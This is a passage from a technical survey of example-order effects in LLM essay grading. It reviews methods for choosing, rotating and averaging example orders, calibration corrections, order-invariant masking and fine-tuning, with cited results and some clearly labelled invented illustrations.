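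The connections carried over less reliably between a base model and the version trained to follow instructions. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the Qwen base model recovered 92% of the effect in that model, but the top 5% from the instruction-trained version recovered only 29%. A correction designed for one version could therefore fail on the other.

Kapetanovic and colleagues recorded token probabilities in GPT-4.1. These are outputs, so they can't show which layers a prior score affects.

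### From labels to essay grades

If essay graders work like the two-class models, an example's influence should depend on its similarity to the new essay as well as its position. The readers pick out labels whose texts match the new essay, so a strong essay's grade would depend mainly on the high-scoring example, wherever it appeared in the prompt. A borderline essay would match several examples about equally, so the readers' bias toward late labels would affect its grade more. The order effect should therefore be largest on borderline essays, even without counting how easily a small shift in probability can push them over a grade boundary.

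Repeated grades may matter too. In Qwen3-4B, the readers mostly stay inactive until some label has occurred twice. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 60–80% of the time with two. In Yoshida's experiment, HHL repeats a grade but LMH and HML do not, so these sequences could have activated the readers to different degrees. A rubric that lists the digits 1 to 5 might also count as the first occurrence of each grade. Nobody has tested either possibility.

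A model with no average order effect may still be sensitive to the order of its examples. GPT-4's scores hardly depended on the last example essay, which could mean that it weighs all positions equally or that opposing influences cancel out. If they cancel out, a change of layout or topic could stop them from doing so. Outside researchers can't check which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4's parameters.

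Copying heads may not explain the whole shift in essay scores, because the last example could also make a judge more lenient or more severe. Researchers could test this on an open model by scoring the same essays after each of the six orders of three examples, with and without the brakes. They would record the probability of every grade.

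## Trials of choosing, rotating and averaging example orders

Users can reduce order effects without changing the model by searching for an order that works well, or by scoring every text under several orders and combining the results. Both methods need extra model calls, so it makes sense to measure the effect first.

### A test for order effects

The test needs the prompt's examples and a sample of texts like the ones the model will grade, but no human grades. With three examples, the user scores every text under all six orders, then repeats one of those orders several times at the temperature planned for the real grading. For 50 essays, six orders and five repeats take 550 calls. These results are invented:

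| Order | Average score | Run of LMH | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | 3.24 | First | 3.24 |
| MLH | 3.20 | Second | 3.22 |
| LHM | 3.04 | Third | 3.26 |
| HLM | 3.02 | Fourth | 3.22 |
| MHL | 2.88 | Fifth | 3.24 |
| HML | 2.84 | Sixth | 3.26 |

The averages span 0.40 points across the orders but 0.04 across the repeats, so random variation can't explain the difference. They also fall from 3.22 with the high essay last to 2.86 with the low one last, which is consistent with a recency effect. Increases and decreases in individual scores can cancel out in an average, so the user should also compare flip rates, the share of essays whose scores change. If 30% of essays change score between two orders and 10% change between two repeats, most of the changes between orders come from the order itself.

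Fifty essays are enough to detect only a large shift. If the difference between two orders has a standard deviation of 0.6 points across essays, the average difference over 50 essays has a standard error of 0.6/√50, or about 0.08. A shift of 0.1 points would be too small to establish with 50 essays, but 400 essays would reduce the standard error to 0.03.

The prompt has only one low-graded essay, so any effect of putting it last could come from its text rather than its grade. A second set of examples would help separate the two. At temperature 0, repeated runs may agree almost perfectly, which makes any change in scores look important. A fairer comparison is then the change produced by a trivial rewording of the instructions, like the ones Xie and Alanwar used for batches.

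### Choosing an order by the spread of its predictions

Lu and colleagues had found that bad orders mostly lead a model to give one label far too often. Their remedy looks for this symptom and needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt:

1. Write the four examples in all 24 orders.
2. After each order, let the model continue the prompt, so that it writes a new example. A high temperature keeps these texts varied.
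3. Pool the new texts as probes and discard the labels that the model wrote for them, which may be wrong.
4. Have the model label every probe under each of the 24 orders.
5. Calculate an entropy for each order and keep the four orders with the highest values.

If $p_v$ is the share of probes that get label $v$, the main version, GlobalE, uses

$$\text{GlobalE}=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v.$$

The entropy of the predicted labels is zero when every probe gets the same label and highest when all labels are equally common. A second version, LocalE, averages the entropy of the model's label probabilities over the probes, so orders that make the model very confident on every probe get low values. If each of the 24 orders produces one probe, the method takes 24 calls to write the probes and 576 to label them.

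Across eleven tasks and all model sizes, GlobalE raised accuracy by an average of 13% relative to a random order, and LocalE by 9.6%. On SST-2, GlobalE raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. Using two of the four examples to test orders of the other two gave only 71.4%.

The largest GPT-3 gained less, because order affected it less. GlobalE left its accuracy on SST-2 at 93.9% and raised its accuracy on Subj from 71.2% to 76.3%. On SST-5, the five-level task closest to grading, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.2%. Only two sets of examples were tested, so this drop could be chance.

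### When the true grades are uneven

High entropy is a sensible goal only if the labels are about equally common. Take 100 essays of which 10 deserve a low grade, 60 a medium and 30 a high one, and two invented orders:

| Order | Low | Medium | High | Entropy | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 58 | 30 | 0.93 | 2 |
| B | 33 | 34 | 33 | 1.10 | 26 |

GlobalE would choose B, although B must misgrade at least 26 essays. A's totals are consistent with as few as two misgraded essays, though it might misgrade more.

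Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, raise this objection and propose comparing the predictions with the true shares of the labels, when the user knows them. For each order, they average the model's label probabilities over a set of unlabelled texts. With $\hat P(y)$ as this average for label $y$ and $Q(y)$ as the label's true share, they choose the orders with the smallest divergence,

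$$D=\sum_y \hat P(y)\log\frac{\hat P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

If the average probabilities match the counts above, $D$ is 0.002 for A and 0.232 for B, so this rule chooses A. When the shares are unknown, they set all the $Q(y)$ equal. If they also have no unlabelled texts, they give the model a blank text and choose the orders that bring the model's probabilities closest to equal.

They tested this on 13 classification tasks with eight examples per prompt. They drew 24 of the 40,320 possible orders and kept the best four. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two largest models.

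| How the orders were chosen | OPT-13B, even labels | OPT-13B, uneven labels | LLaMA-13B, even labels | LLaMA-13B, uneven labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.9 | 52.7 | 83.4 | 59.8 |
| GlobalE | 80.4 | 53.8 | 85.1 | 62.4 |
| Blank text | 82.7 | 53.2 | 83.9 | 60.3 |
| Equal shares assumed | 81.5 | 54.2 | 85.5 | 62.5 |
| True shares known | 84.2 | 57.2 | 85.4 | 64.2 |
| Best orders, chosen with the right answers | 84.6 | 59.0 | 85.9 | 66.7 |

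On the uneven tasks, using the true shares raised scores by 3.0 and 1.7 points over assuming equal shares. Assuming equal shares still beat a random order, so it did less harm than the objection implies. However, the division into even and uneven tasks is doubtful. The paper lists DBPedia and Subj as uneven and TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, as even, but Lu and colleagues list all three the opposite way.

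The blank-text rule makes little sense for essay grades, because an empty essay deserves the lowest grade, not an even chance of each. If a teacher takes the known shares from last year's class, the method would favour orders that give this year's class the same spread of grades, even if this year's students write better. Matching the shares also doesn't show whether the right essays got the high grades.

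### Searching with labelled texts

A user with labelled texts can measure how well each order does. Li and colleagues, in *Order Matters*, tried up to 128 random orders and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate labelled set. In classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and using more than about 250 labelled texts brought little improvement. The 98% is a share of the best accuracy, not of the possible gain, so it can be high even where an average order would already have done well.

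Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, replaced the purely random draws with draws from a Plackett–Luce distribution that improves as the search goes on. The distribution gives each example $i$ a number $\theta_i$ and fills the positions from first to last. At each step, an example's chance of being next is $e^{\theta_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\theta}$ over the examples still left. If $e^{\theta}$ is 2 for the low essay and 1 for each of the others, LMH has a probability of 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4, and HML has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.

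The search starts with equal numbers. In each of 15 rounds, it draws 15 orders, measures their accuracy on labelled texts, and adjusts the numbers to make the best three more likely. It then draws ten orders from the final distribution and keeps the one that is most accurate on labelled texts it hasn't used. A single distribution can't represent a rule like "if this example comes first, that one should come second", so a variant called PLR-4 combines four of them.

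The table gives average accuracy on five classification tasks, in per cent. The random search tried as many orders as PLR did.

| Model | Examples | Original order | Random search | PLR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 79.9 |

With four examples, random search provided most of the gain, as expected with only 24 possible orders. With four SST-5 examples, PLR-4 did no better than random search on either model. PLR is more useful with 32 examples, where random draws cover almost none of the possible orders. It also works on mathematics problems, where the methods based on label shares don't apply.

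PLR also did better than the entropy methods in these tests, but that comparison is questionable. Batorski and Swoboda describe GlobalE and LocalE as favouring confident, low-entropy predictions, whereas Lu and colleagues' original methods chose the orders with the highest entropy. If Batorski and Swoboda's code followed their description, they didn't test the original methods.

PLR used 1,000 labelled texts, 800 for the search rounds and 200 for the final choice. If each round uses all 800, the search takes about 182,000 calls. The search would be pointless for a prompt with three example essays, since testing all six orders on 1,000 texts takes 6,000 calls.

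An order chosen for its agreement with human grades may work because it offsets the model's tendency to score too low or too high, as placing a low-graded essay last did for one of Yoshida's GPT-3.5 versions. This is a reason to repeat the search for an order whenever the model or the type of essay changes.

### Rotating the examples

Averaging over orders avoids having to decide which order is best. The cheapest systematic way is to rotate the examples by moving the first one to the end each time. The rotations LMH, MHL and HLM put each essay once in every position, including the last. In the halving-weight illustration from the previous section, they give

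$$\frac{2+2\cdot3+4\cdot4}{7}\approx3.43,\qquad \frac{3+2\cdot4+4\cdot2}{7}\approx2.71,\qquad \frac{4+2\cdot2+4\cdot3}{7}\approx2.86,$$

and their mean is 3.00, the plain average of the three grades. This doesn't depend on the halving. For any position weights, the mean over the rotations is $(w_1+w_2+w_3)(2+3+4)/3$, so all three essays count equally.

Averaging two orders can be enough. LMH and its reverse, HML, give scores of 3.43 and 2.57, which also average 3.00, but only because the medium grade lies halfway between the other two.

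Rotation removes an effect completely only if each position adds its own fixed contribution. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) describes an effect that rotation doesn't reduce at all. If the examples are arranged in a circle, LMH, MHL and HLM run in one direction, and HML, MLH and LHM run in the other. Suppose a model's scores are 0.2 points too high in the first direction and 0.2 points too low in the second. Averaging the three rotations of LMH then still gives a score that is 0.2 points too high. A test that compared only those three orders would miss this error, so the test for order effects needs all six.

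With an odd number of examples, full balance takes twice as many orders as examples, so three essays need all six possible orders. With an even number, it can take only as many orders as examples. For four examples A, B, C and D, one Williams design uses the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each example takes every position once, and the reverse of each order is also in the set.

Yuan and Yuan compared these designs on seven open models that answered multiple-choice questions and on five that judged sets of four answers. The table shows how much of the variance due to order remained after averaging.

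| Orders used | Six answer options, six orders | Four judged answers, four orders |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.0–16.9% | 21.7% |
| Rotations | 4.5–13.5% | 6.0–10.8% |
| Williams design | 2.0–6.6% | 3.3–7.7% |

With only two orders, all five judges made more stable choices when the second order was the reverse of the first than when it was a neighbouring rotation. These experiments reordered answer options and competing answers, so the percentages may differ for graded examples. More stable results weren't clearly more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, the Williams design was 0.7 points more accurate than rotation on average, which didn't meet the significance threshold set in advance.

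### Repeating one order or averaging several

As with Lail and Markham's repeated runs, repeating one order reduces only the random part of a score. If $b$ is the shift from the chosen order, $\sigma^2$ the random variance of one run and $\tau^2$ the variance between orders, the expected squared errors after $k$ runs are

$$\text{one order repeated: } b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k},\qquad k\text{ random orders: }\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{k}.$$

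The second formula assumes many possible orders. Three examples have only six, so averaging over distinct random orders reduces the order variance faster than the formula predicts, and averaging over three of the six leaves 20% of it. The next table assumes that order variation and random variation each have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square distance from the average over all orders.

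| Plan | Calls per essay | Order variance left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order, once | 1 | 100% | 0.42 |
| One order, three times | 3 | 100% | 0.35 |
| One order, six times | 6 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Three different random orders | 3 | 20% | 0.22 |
| Three rotations, if position effects add up | 3 | 0% | 0.17 |
| All six orders | 6 | 0% | 0.12 |

The closest test on scoring is *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), which reordered the rubric's five score descriptions rather than graded examples. Six open models scored each text ten times at temperature 0. Across the ten prompts, the descriptions appeared in a balanced set of rotations and reversals, in random orders, or in the same order every time.

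The balanced set correlated better with human scores than the repeated single order did in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.018 to 0.083. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8% of the balanced set's improvement over a single call. In the models that benefited, the first three of the ten orders gave about two thirds of the gain, and the first five gave 85%. The formula for random orders gives similar figures, 74% and 89%.

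The improvement was mainly in models strongly biased toward certain positions. Averaging removes differences between orders but leaves errors that all the orders share, such as scores that are too harsh overall or skewed by an unbalanced mix of example grades.

Some evaluations can't detect a shift in scores that remains after repeated runs are averaged. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, had several models rate the research quality of 2,780 articles. Averaging repeated runs of the same prompt seemed to help with every model, but they measured success by rank correlation, which doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount.

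For every call, their few-shot prompt contained four articles, one for each quality level, each drawn at random from two candidates. Averaging the scores from such calls also evens out the peculiarities of individual example texts, which reordering can't do. They found only weak evidence that the examples helped.

### Majority votes and means

Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs*, tried taking a majority vote across example orders. GPT-3 sorted 350 Swedish sentences from policy documents into six categories by how they described a father's role, using 15 labelled examples in three random orders. The researchers measured agreement with three human coders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

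| Example order | Kappa |
|---|---|
| First | 0.494 |
| Second | 0.483 |
| Third | 0.466 |
| Average of the three | 0.480 |
| Majority vote | 0.484 |

The vote did slightly better than the average order and slightly worse than the best. Lupo and colleagues recommend choosing the best order when human labels are available and voting when they aren't. The evidence for both recommendations is weak, because the best and worst orders differed by only about seven sentences in raw agreement, and the researchers didn't repeat any order to measure random variation. They also chose the best order using the same sentences that produced its score, so part of its lead may be luck.

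Categories such as "caring" and "passive" can't be averaged, so a vote is the natural choice there. For grades, the mean uses more of the information. Suppose that an essay deserves 3.6 and that the three rotations shift its score by the same amounts as in the halving-weight illustration:

| Order | Shift | Score before rounding | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | +0.43 | 4.03 | 4 |
| MHL | −0.29 | 3.31 | 3 |
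| HLM | −0.14 | 3.46 | 3 |

The majority grade is 3, although 3.6 rounds to 4. The three shifts add up to zero, but two are negative, and a majority vote doesn't account for their size. The mean of the printed scores is 3.33, which also rounds to 3. Only the mean of the unrounded scores recovers 3.6, so it is better to average the probability-weighted scores where the provider releases the probabilities.

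One wildly wrong score can't move a vote or a median. The median also gives an answer when a vote would tie, as when three orders produce scores of 2, 3 and 4.

### What each remedy costs

Searching for a good order takes model calls only once, before grading starts, while averaging over orders adds calls for every essay. Averaging over three rotations takes two more calls per essay than using a single order, so after $C/2$ essays it has used as many extra calls as a search that takes $C$ calls.

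| Method | Labelled texts besides the examples | Calls before grading | Essays at which rotation costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank text, 24 orders | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| GlobalE, 24 orders | 0 | 600 | 300 |
| Label shares, 24 orders and 256 unlabelled texts | 0 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Random search, 32 orders | 250 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| PLR | 1,000 | up to 182,000 | up to 91,000 |

For a class of 30, rotation needs 60 extra calls and no labelled essays. Only the blank-text rule needs fewer resources, but it is poorly suited to essays. A search makes more sense for a large examination with many marked scripts.

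Caching makes averaging less expensive because every essay reuses the same three prompt beginnings. In the earlier caching example, scoring an essay with three orders would cost as much as 1,800 full-price tokens, compared with 3,300 for a single call without caching. Lupo and colleagues paid $93 to label 1,910 sentences once with GPT-3 in 2023. Labeling them with three orders would have cost about $279, more than the $235 they estimated for one student coder.

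A user who can make only one call per essay must either use the same example order for every essay or pick a random order for each. A fixed order shifts most scores in the same direction, which has little effect on the ranking but can move many essays across a pass mark. Random orders keep the class average close to the average over all orders, but two equally good essays may get different grades because their prompts listed the examples in different orders.

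## Trials of correcting scores and of making models ignore order

Instead of averaging over several orders, a user can keep one order and correct the scores afterwards, or change the model so that order affects its answer little or not at all. Corrections take little compute, but most were designed for classification and fit essay grades badly. Some changes to the model guarantee the same answer for every order, but they require access to its internals, which commercial services don't usually give.

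### Dividing by the probabilities for a blank text

Zhao and colleagues, who found the recency bias in GPT-3, also proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The user keeps the examples, replaces the text to be graded with a meaningless one such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. After two labelled film reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. An unbiased prompt would give 50%, so the excess measures this prompt's bias.

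The correction divides each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the blank one. To see why this can work, suppose that the logit for grade $k$ is the sum of a part $s_k(x)$ that depends on the essay and a part $b_k$ that depends on the rest of the prompt, including the order of the examples. If the blank text favours no grade, then

$$P(k\mid x)\propto e^{s_k(x)}e^{b_k},\qquad P(k\mid\text{blank})\propto e^{b_k},\qquad \frac{P(k\mid x)}{P(k\mid\text{blank})}\propto e^{s_k(x)}.$$

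The prompt's part cancels. Here is an invented case:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank text | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Essay | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Essay divided by blank text | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The most likely grade moves from high to medium. With the grades coded as 2, 3 and 4, the mean score falls from 3.25 to 2.97. With only two labels, the division simply changes the cut-off, so a film review in the example above would need a probability above 61.8% to count as positive.

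The next table shows GPT-3's average per cent accuracy with four examples. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over five random sets of examples. The AGNews task is to sort news items into four topics.

| Task | Parameters | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 2.7 billion | 43.3 (8.3) | 71.1 (8.5) |
| AGNews | 175 billion | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| SST-2 | 2.7 billion | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) |
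| SST-2 | 175 billion | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| TREC | 2.7 billion | 25.8 (11.5) | 38.6 (13.2) |
| TREC | 175 billion | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) |

These were large gains in 2021, but they don't measure how much of the order effect the correction removed. Each set of examples came in one arbitrary order, so the deviations mix the choice of examples with their order. The paper gives its largest gain as 30.0 points, though its own results include a rise from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. Both gains came from prompts with no examples, so there was no order to correct. In those prompts, the correction removed the model's general preference for some label names, such as "book" over "artist".

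The choice of blank text also affects accuracy. On SST-2 with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with "the" as the blank text, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three blank texts, which gave 79.0%.

### A blank essay deserves a low grade

The derivation assumes that the blank text favours no grade. That is reasonable for film reviews, but a sensible grader gives an empty essay the lowest grade. In the next invented case, a grader unaffected by order would assign the low, medium and high grades probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a blank text, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the essay. The order LMH then raises the odds of the higher grades, and HML lowers them.

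| Order | Blank text (low, medium, high) | Essay, uncorrected | Mean score | Essay, corrected | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMH | 0.53, 0.33, 0.14 | 0.15, 0.48, 0.36 | 3.21 | 0.07, 0.33, 0.60 | 3.53 |
| HML | 0.66, 0.27, 0.07 | 0.25, 0.51, 0.24 | 2.99 | 0.07, 0.33, 0.60 | 3.53 |

The correction removes the order effect, but it also gives a medium essay a high score, because it treats the low scores that a blank text deserves as bias. A possible repair is to multiply the quotients by the geometric mean of the blank text's probabilities over all the orders. In this example those averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the essay gets a mean score of 3.10 in both orders. With three examples, the repair takes six extra calls before grading starts and none afterwards. It is an inference from the algebra, and none of the studies here tried it.

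Even then, the correction works only if the order multiplies the odds between two grades by the same factor for every essay, which copying the last grade doesn't do. In the earlier illustration, an essay's mean score rose from 2.25 to 2.425 because the model copied the last example's 4 one time in ten. If the blank text would otherwise get all five grades with equal probability, copying raises its probability of a 4 from 0.20 to 0.28. Dividing the essay's grade probabilities by the blank text's then brings the essay's mean down to 2.34, which leaves about half of the shift.

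The method also needs the probabilities, which some services don't release. Dividing by ordinary blank-text values rarely changes the grade when a judge puts nearly all the probability on one score, as Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did in Kumar and colleagues' study. Grades such as 3.5 are also a problem because they usually take several tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier corrections rely on single-token labels, and proposes one that covers the whole label.

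The user has to repeat the blank-text calls whenever the examples or their order change. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) deals with systems that choose new examples for every text, which would have to repeat these calls each time. With three blank texts per prompt, such a system would make four calls per essay instead of one, whereas scoring each essay under three rotations takes three.

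### Estimating the bias from real texts

Later methods replace the blank text with something closer to real texts. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, with two labels, each method compares the log-odds of "positive" for the new text with a reference value, and the methods differ only in where that value comes from.

| Method | Source of the reference value | Difficulty with essays |
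|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | A blank text | An empty essay deserves the lowest grade |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the real texts | A jumble of words deserves it too |
| Batch calibration | The average over a batch of real texts | The grades may not be equally common |

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) introduced domain-context calibration. The method builds a text of average length from words drawn at random from the unlabelled texts, records the model's label probabilities for it, and averages them over several such texts. Because the random words come from the subject's own vocabulary, the method also corrects for words that push a model towards one label regardless of what the text means.

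In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) estimated the bias from the model's average probabilities on the real texts. They reported better results than earlier corrections on more than ten language and image classification tasks with Google's PaLM 2 and the image model CLIP. For essays, this avoids the empty page but brings back the problem of uneven grades. Suppose a grader has no bias and its average probabilities for a class are 0.1 low, 0.6 medium and 0.3 high. An essay with probabilities of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.30 is most likely medium. Dividing by the averages and rescaling gives 0.44, 0.27 and 0.29, so the essay would get a low grade only because low grades are rare in that class. If the teacher knows the true shares of the grades, multiplying by them prevents this. *Label Collapse* treats batch calibration as a way to locate a bias and not as "a deployable fix".

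There is little evidence on how well these corrections work for ordered scores. Wang and colleagues applied contextual calibration to their ordered categories, but to correct for the order in which the prompt listed the labels, not the order of the examples. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, tested a different logit calibration, CapCal, on models that graded 20 search results per prompt from 0 to 3. They kept the results above a cut-off and measured how much the kept sets overlapped when the results came in another order, with 1 meaning identical sets. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, the overlap was 0.439 without CapCal and 0.427 with it. The order of the texts being graded may affect scores differently from the order of graded examples, but this result is a reason not to expect much from such corrections.

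### A fixed offset from human grades

A simpler correction needs no probabilities. A teacher grades a sample of essays, calculates how far the model's scores are above or below the human grades on average, and adjusts all later scores by that amount. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, recommend this as the first step before using a model as a grader. They tested five open models, without examples in the prompt, on three collections totaling almost 40,000 essays. Most of the models graded too harshly, especially on grammar and spelling conventions.

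They don't report results after a correction, but the formula for QWK in terms of means and variances gives an estimate. The table gives the estimates based on their figures for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, prompted with only the names of the criteria and the scale. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by learners of English, and ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American school students.

| Collection and criterion | Model minus human, in points | QWK as reported | QWK after an exact offset |
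|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ASAP 2.0, overall | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| DREsS, content | +0.18 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

These estimates are rough, because the published figures are averages over two parts of each collection and real scores have to stay on the scale. An offset could more than double agreement on grammar but would barely improve it on content, where the model's errors go in both directions. An offset also can't widen the spread of the model's grammar scores, which was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.54 against 0.69 for the human scores.

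Kucia and colleagues also calculated how many human-graded essays it takes to detect a bias. They increased the sample in steps of five until a 95% interval for the average difference no longer included zero. On ELLIPSE, five essays were enough for at least 90% of the combinations of model, criterion and prompt. On ASAP 2.0, the median was ten essays, but one combination needed 1,460.

Measuring a bias takes more essays than detecting it. The figures for grammar imply that the difference between model and human scores has a standard deviation of about 0.63 points across essays. An offset estimated from five essays would have a margin of error of more than half a point, so a teacher who used it to correct scores could replace the bias with another error. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 150 essays.

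An offset measures the model's severity and the order effect together, so it is valid only for the prompt that produced it. In the invented test of six orders, the average score was 3.24 after LMH and 2.84 after HML. If the human average is 3.00, the offset for LMH is −0.24. If someone later reverses the examples but keeps that offset, the average becomes 2.60, which is 0.40 too low. Without the offset, it would be only 0.16 too low. A new set of examples, a new model version or a different kind of essay can cause the same kind of error.

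An offset can also remove the severity that remains after averaging over orders. Kucia and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not cover prompts with examples, so combining an offset with averaging is still untested on their data.

### Hiding the order from the model

The order of the examples affects a transformer through its causal mask and its position encoding. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) presents Set-Based Prompting, a method that changes both.

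Their mask stops every example from drawing on the others:

| Tokens in | Can draw on the rubric | On the low essay | On the medium essay | On the high essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low essay | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Medium essay | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| High essay | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New essay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also restart the position count for each example. If the rubric fills positions 1 to 200 and the longest example has 150 tokens, all three examples start at position 201 and the new essay starts at 351. Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. With the mask and the positions changed, nothing else in the calculation depends on the order of the examples either, so they could prove that every order leads to the same output.

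The proof covers only order, so the model can still favour the most frequent grade or score too harshly. Labels such as "Example 1" and "Example 2" break the guarantee, because the numbers put the order back into the text.

The main tests reordered the answer options in multiple-choice questions. On questions about everyday knowledge, the new method's accuracy stayed within the range of two ordinary orders for every model except the instruction-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, the researchers ran all 24 orders of the options for some models. The Llama 2 models did at least as well with the new method as in the middle half of the orders, but Llama 3 did only as well as in its worst order.

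One test did use labelled examples. The models classified financial statements as positive or negative after seeing four examples, three with one label and one with the other, and the single example came either first or last. Hiding the order from the models often gave higher accuracy than counting a statement as correct if the model classified it correctly under either order. This is encouraging, but the task used two classes rather than a scale.

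McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because the model can no longer process each example in light of the others and because it was not trained on such inputs. The first reason could matter for grading, since a medium-scoring essay is easier to place after a low-scoring one. Training can help with the second. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained models on prompts in this format, and accuracy clearly improved on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The training changes only the model's parameters, so the guarantee still holds.

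A batch of answers needs a stricter mask than a set of graded examples. A model grading a new essay should use all the examples before it. But Xie and Alanwar explain that the grades in a batch are independent only if the model computes each one from the shared instructions and that answer alone, and if neither the answer's label nor its position numbers depend on its place in the batch.

### One calculation per example

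Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, avoid an order by never putting two examples in the same prompt. With $N$ examples, the model processes $N$ short prompts, each with one example and the new text. At a chosen layer, the method takes the attention output $f_i$ at the last position of each prompt and averages them:

$$\bar f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i.$$

It then processes the new text without examples, replaces the output at the same layer with $\bar f$, and runs the remaining layers to produce the answer. An average doesn't depend on order, so every order of the examples gives the same result.

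With four examples, the method raised Llama 2's accuracy on all five classification tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 53.0% to 65.2% on RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another, and from 54.9% to 58.7% on SST-2. The 13-billion version went from 63.8% to 69.7% on SST-2. Some of these baselines are close to guessing, so a stronger model might gain less. On SST-2 with two to five examples, the method did better than 60% to 90% of the ordinary orders, so a good order could still beat it. English-to-French translation became slightly worse, with the smaller model's quality score falling from 66.4 to 65.9.

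The best layer depends on the model and the task, and Zhang and colleagues chose it using 300 labelled texts. Early layers didn't work at all. Batch-ICL took 513 seconds for the AGNews test, compared with 697 for ordinary prompts. For essays, Batch-ICL could be slower, because the model has to process each new essay once with each example and once without any. With three examples, it processes each essay four times, whereas an ordinary prompt with cached examples needs only one pass.

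There were no tests on scores. Zhao and colleagues found that when a prompt had only one example, GPT-3 often just repeated its label. Averaging the scores from three one-example prompts might cancel out the pull toward each example's score if the examples are one low, one medium and one high essay, but probably wouldn't if two are high and one is low.

### Training for the same answer in every order

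Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to order without changing the prompt. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, tried to offset the effect of the causal mask by training models with two goals. The first is that the internal representation of an early example should resemble the one it would have in last place. The second is that the vector from which the model predicts its answer should be similar in all orders. Neither goal uses the correct answers to the training questions.

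The test used ten examples in 20 orders on SST-5, the five-level film-review task. The table shows how many of the reviews scored correctly under most orders were scored incorrectly under at least one.

| Model | Unstable before training | Unstable after training | Majority-vote accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 56.6% | 15.9% | 50.1%, 51.8% |
| Llama 13B | 60.5% | 17.1% | 49.1%, 50.5% |
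| Vicuna 7B | 46.9% | 12.3% | 50.2%, 50.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 52.4% | 22.3% | 49.3%, 51.1% |

The training barely reduced accuracy and removed more than half of the instability, but it doesn't guarantee a stable answer for any particular text. The improvement also held with other numbers of examples, though it was smaller for long prompts. For Llama 7B, the unstable share fell from 55.6% to 15.5% with four examples and from 64.3% to 38.5% with fifty. Although SST-5 has an ordered scale, Xiang and colleagues counted only exact matches, so their results don't show how far the answers moved.

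Frohmann and colleagues trained on actual scores. Their models compute the expected grade of each search result from the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. During training, a model scores the same results in $N$ shuffled orders. If $s_i$ is a result's score in order $i$, $\bar s$ its average over the orders and $y$ its target score, the training minimises the average over all results of

$$(s_1-y)^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar s)^2.$$

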